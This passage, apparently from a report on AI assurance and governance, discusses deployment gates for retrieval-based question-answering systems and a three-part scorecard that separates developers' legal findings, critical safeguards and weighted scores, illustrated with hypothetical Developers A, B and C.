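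The researchers have not yet validated their method. They tested only two models and chose the weights themselves. Two people rated the answers, but the researchers kept only the agreed scores, so nobody can calculate how often the raters disagreed. They plan to test more models and ask experts to check the weights. They did not examine whether models that fail the exclusion criteria cause more harm than models that pass.

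Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, propose gates for business systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They consider two measures non-negotiable: faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved documents support every substantive claim in the answer, and context recall, meaning that the system found all the information it needed. A system that fails the faithfulness gate should not go into use, whatever its other scores. This gate is based on severity, because an invented medical warning can look as authoritative as a real one.

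Badagi and colleagues offer their gates as guidance for engineers, not as the result of a trial, so they do not show that the gates work better than a total. They do point out that the same test on the same system can give different results on different days, and that a provider can change a model without announcing it. One run of one scenario, like the one that disqualified the local model in the Brazilian pilot, is therefore an unreliable basis for a gate. An assessor should repeat the test and set the share of runs that the system must pass.

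### A report with three results

An assessor can avoid many of these problems by publishing legal findings, critical safeguards and a weighted score separately. Suppose we add Developer C to Developers A and B from the earlier examples. Developer C does well on everything outsiders can see but keeps its security secret. The five provisions are security, dangerous-capability testing, a published framework, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The assessor gates the first two at a threshold of 0.6 and gives the other three equal weight.

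| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal findings** | One admitted breach: it left the supported languages out of a transparency report | None known | One disputed allegation that it broke its own framework; no ruling |
| **Critical safeguards** | | | |
| Security of model weights | Not met | Met | Unknown: no outside inspection |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Met | Met | Met |
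| **Weighted score for the rest** | 100 | 70 | 90 |

Under a plain average of all five provisions, A scored 80 and B scored 70. In the new report, A still scores 100 for its excellent paperwork, but a reader can see that its model is unsecured. A regulator would refuse A permission, whatever its score, and ask C for evidence. An investor who wants only companies with adequate safeguards would choose only B for now, and could add C if an auditor confirmed its security.

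Each legal finding needs a date, a jurisdiction and a note on how serious the breach is, so that readers do not treat A's missing languages as seriously as a concealed disaster. A false statement by the developer can put the whole report in doubt. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a court found that a developer had lied about its safeguards, the assessor should change every "met" that depends on the developer's word to "unknown".

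The same failure can appear twice. A developer that promised to secure its weights and did not would have both a legal finding and an unmet safeguard. This does no harm as long as the assessor never adds the parts together. The assessor should also not publish an overall grade beside them, because the grade would combine the parts and many readers would look only at it.
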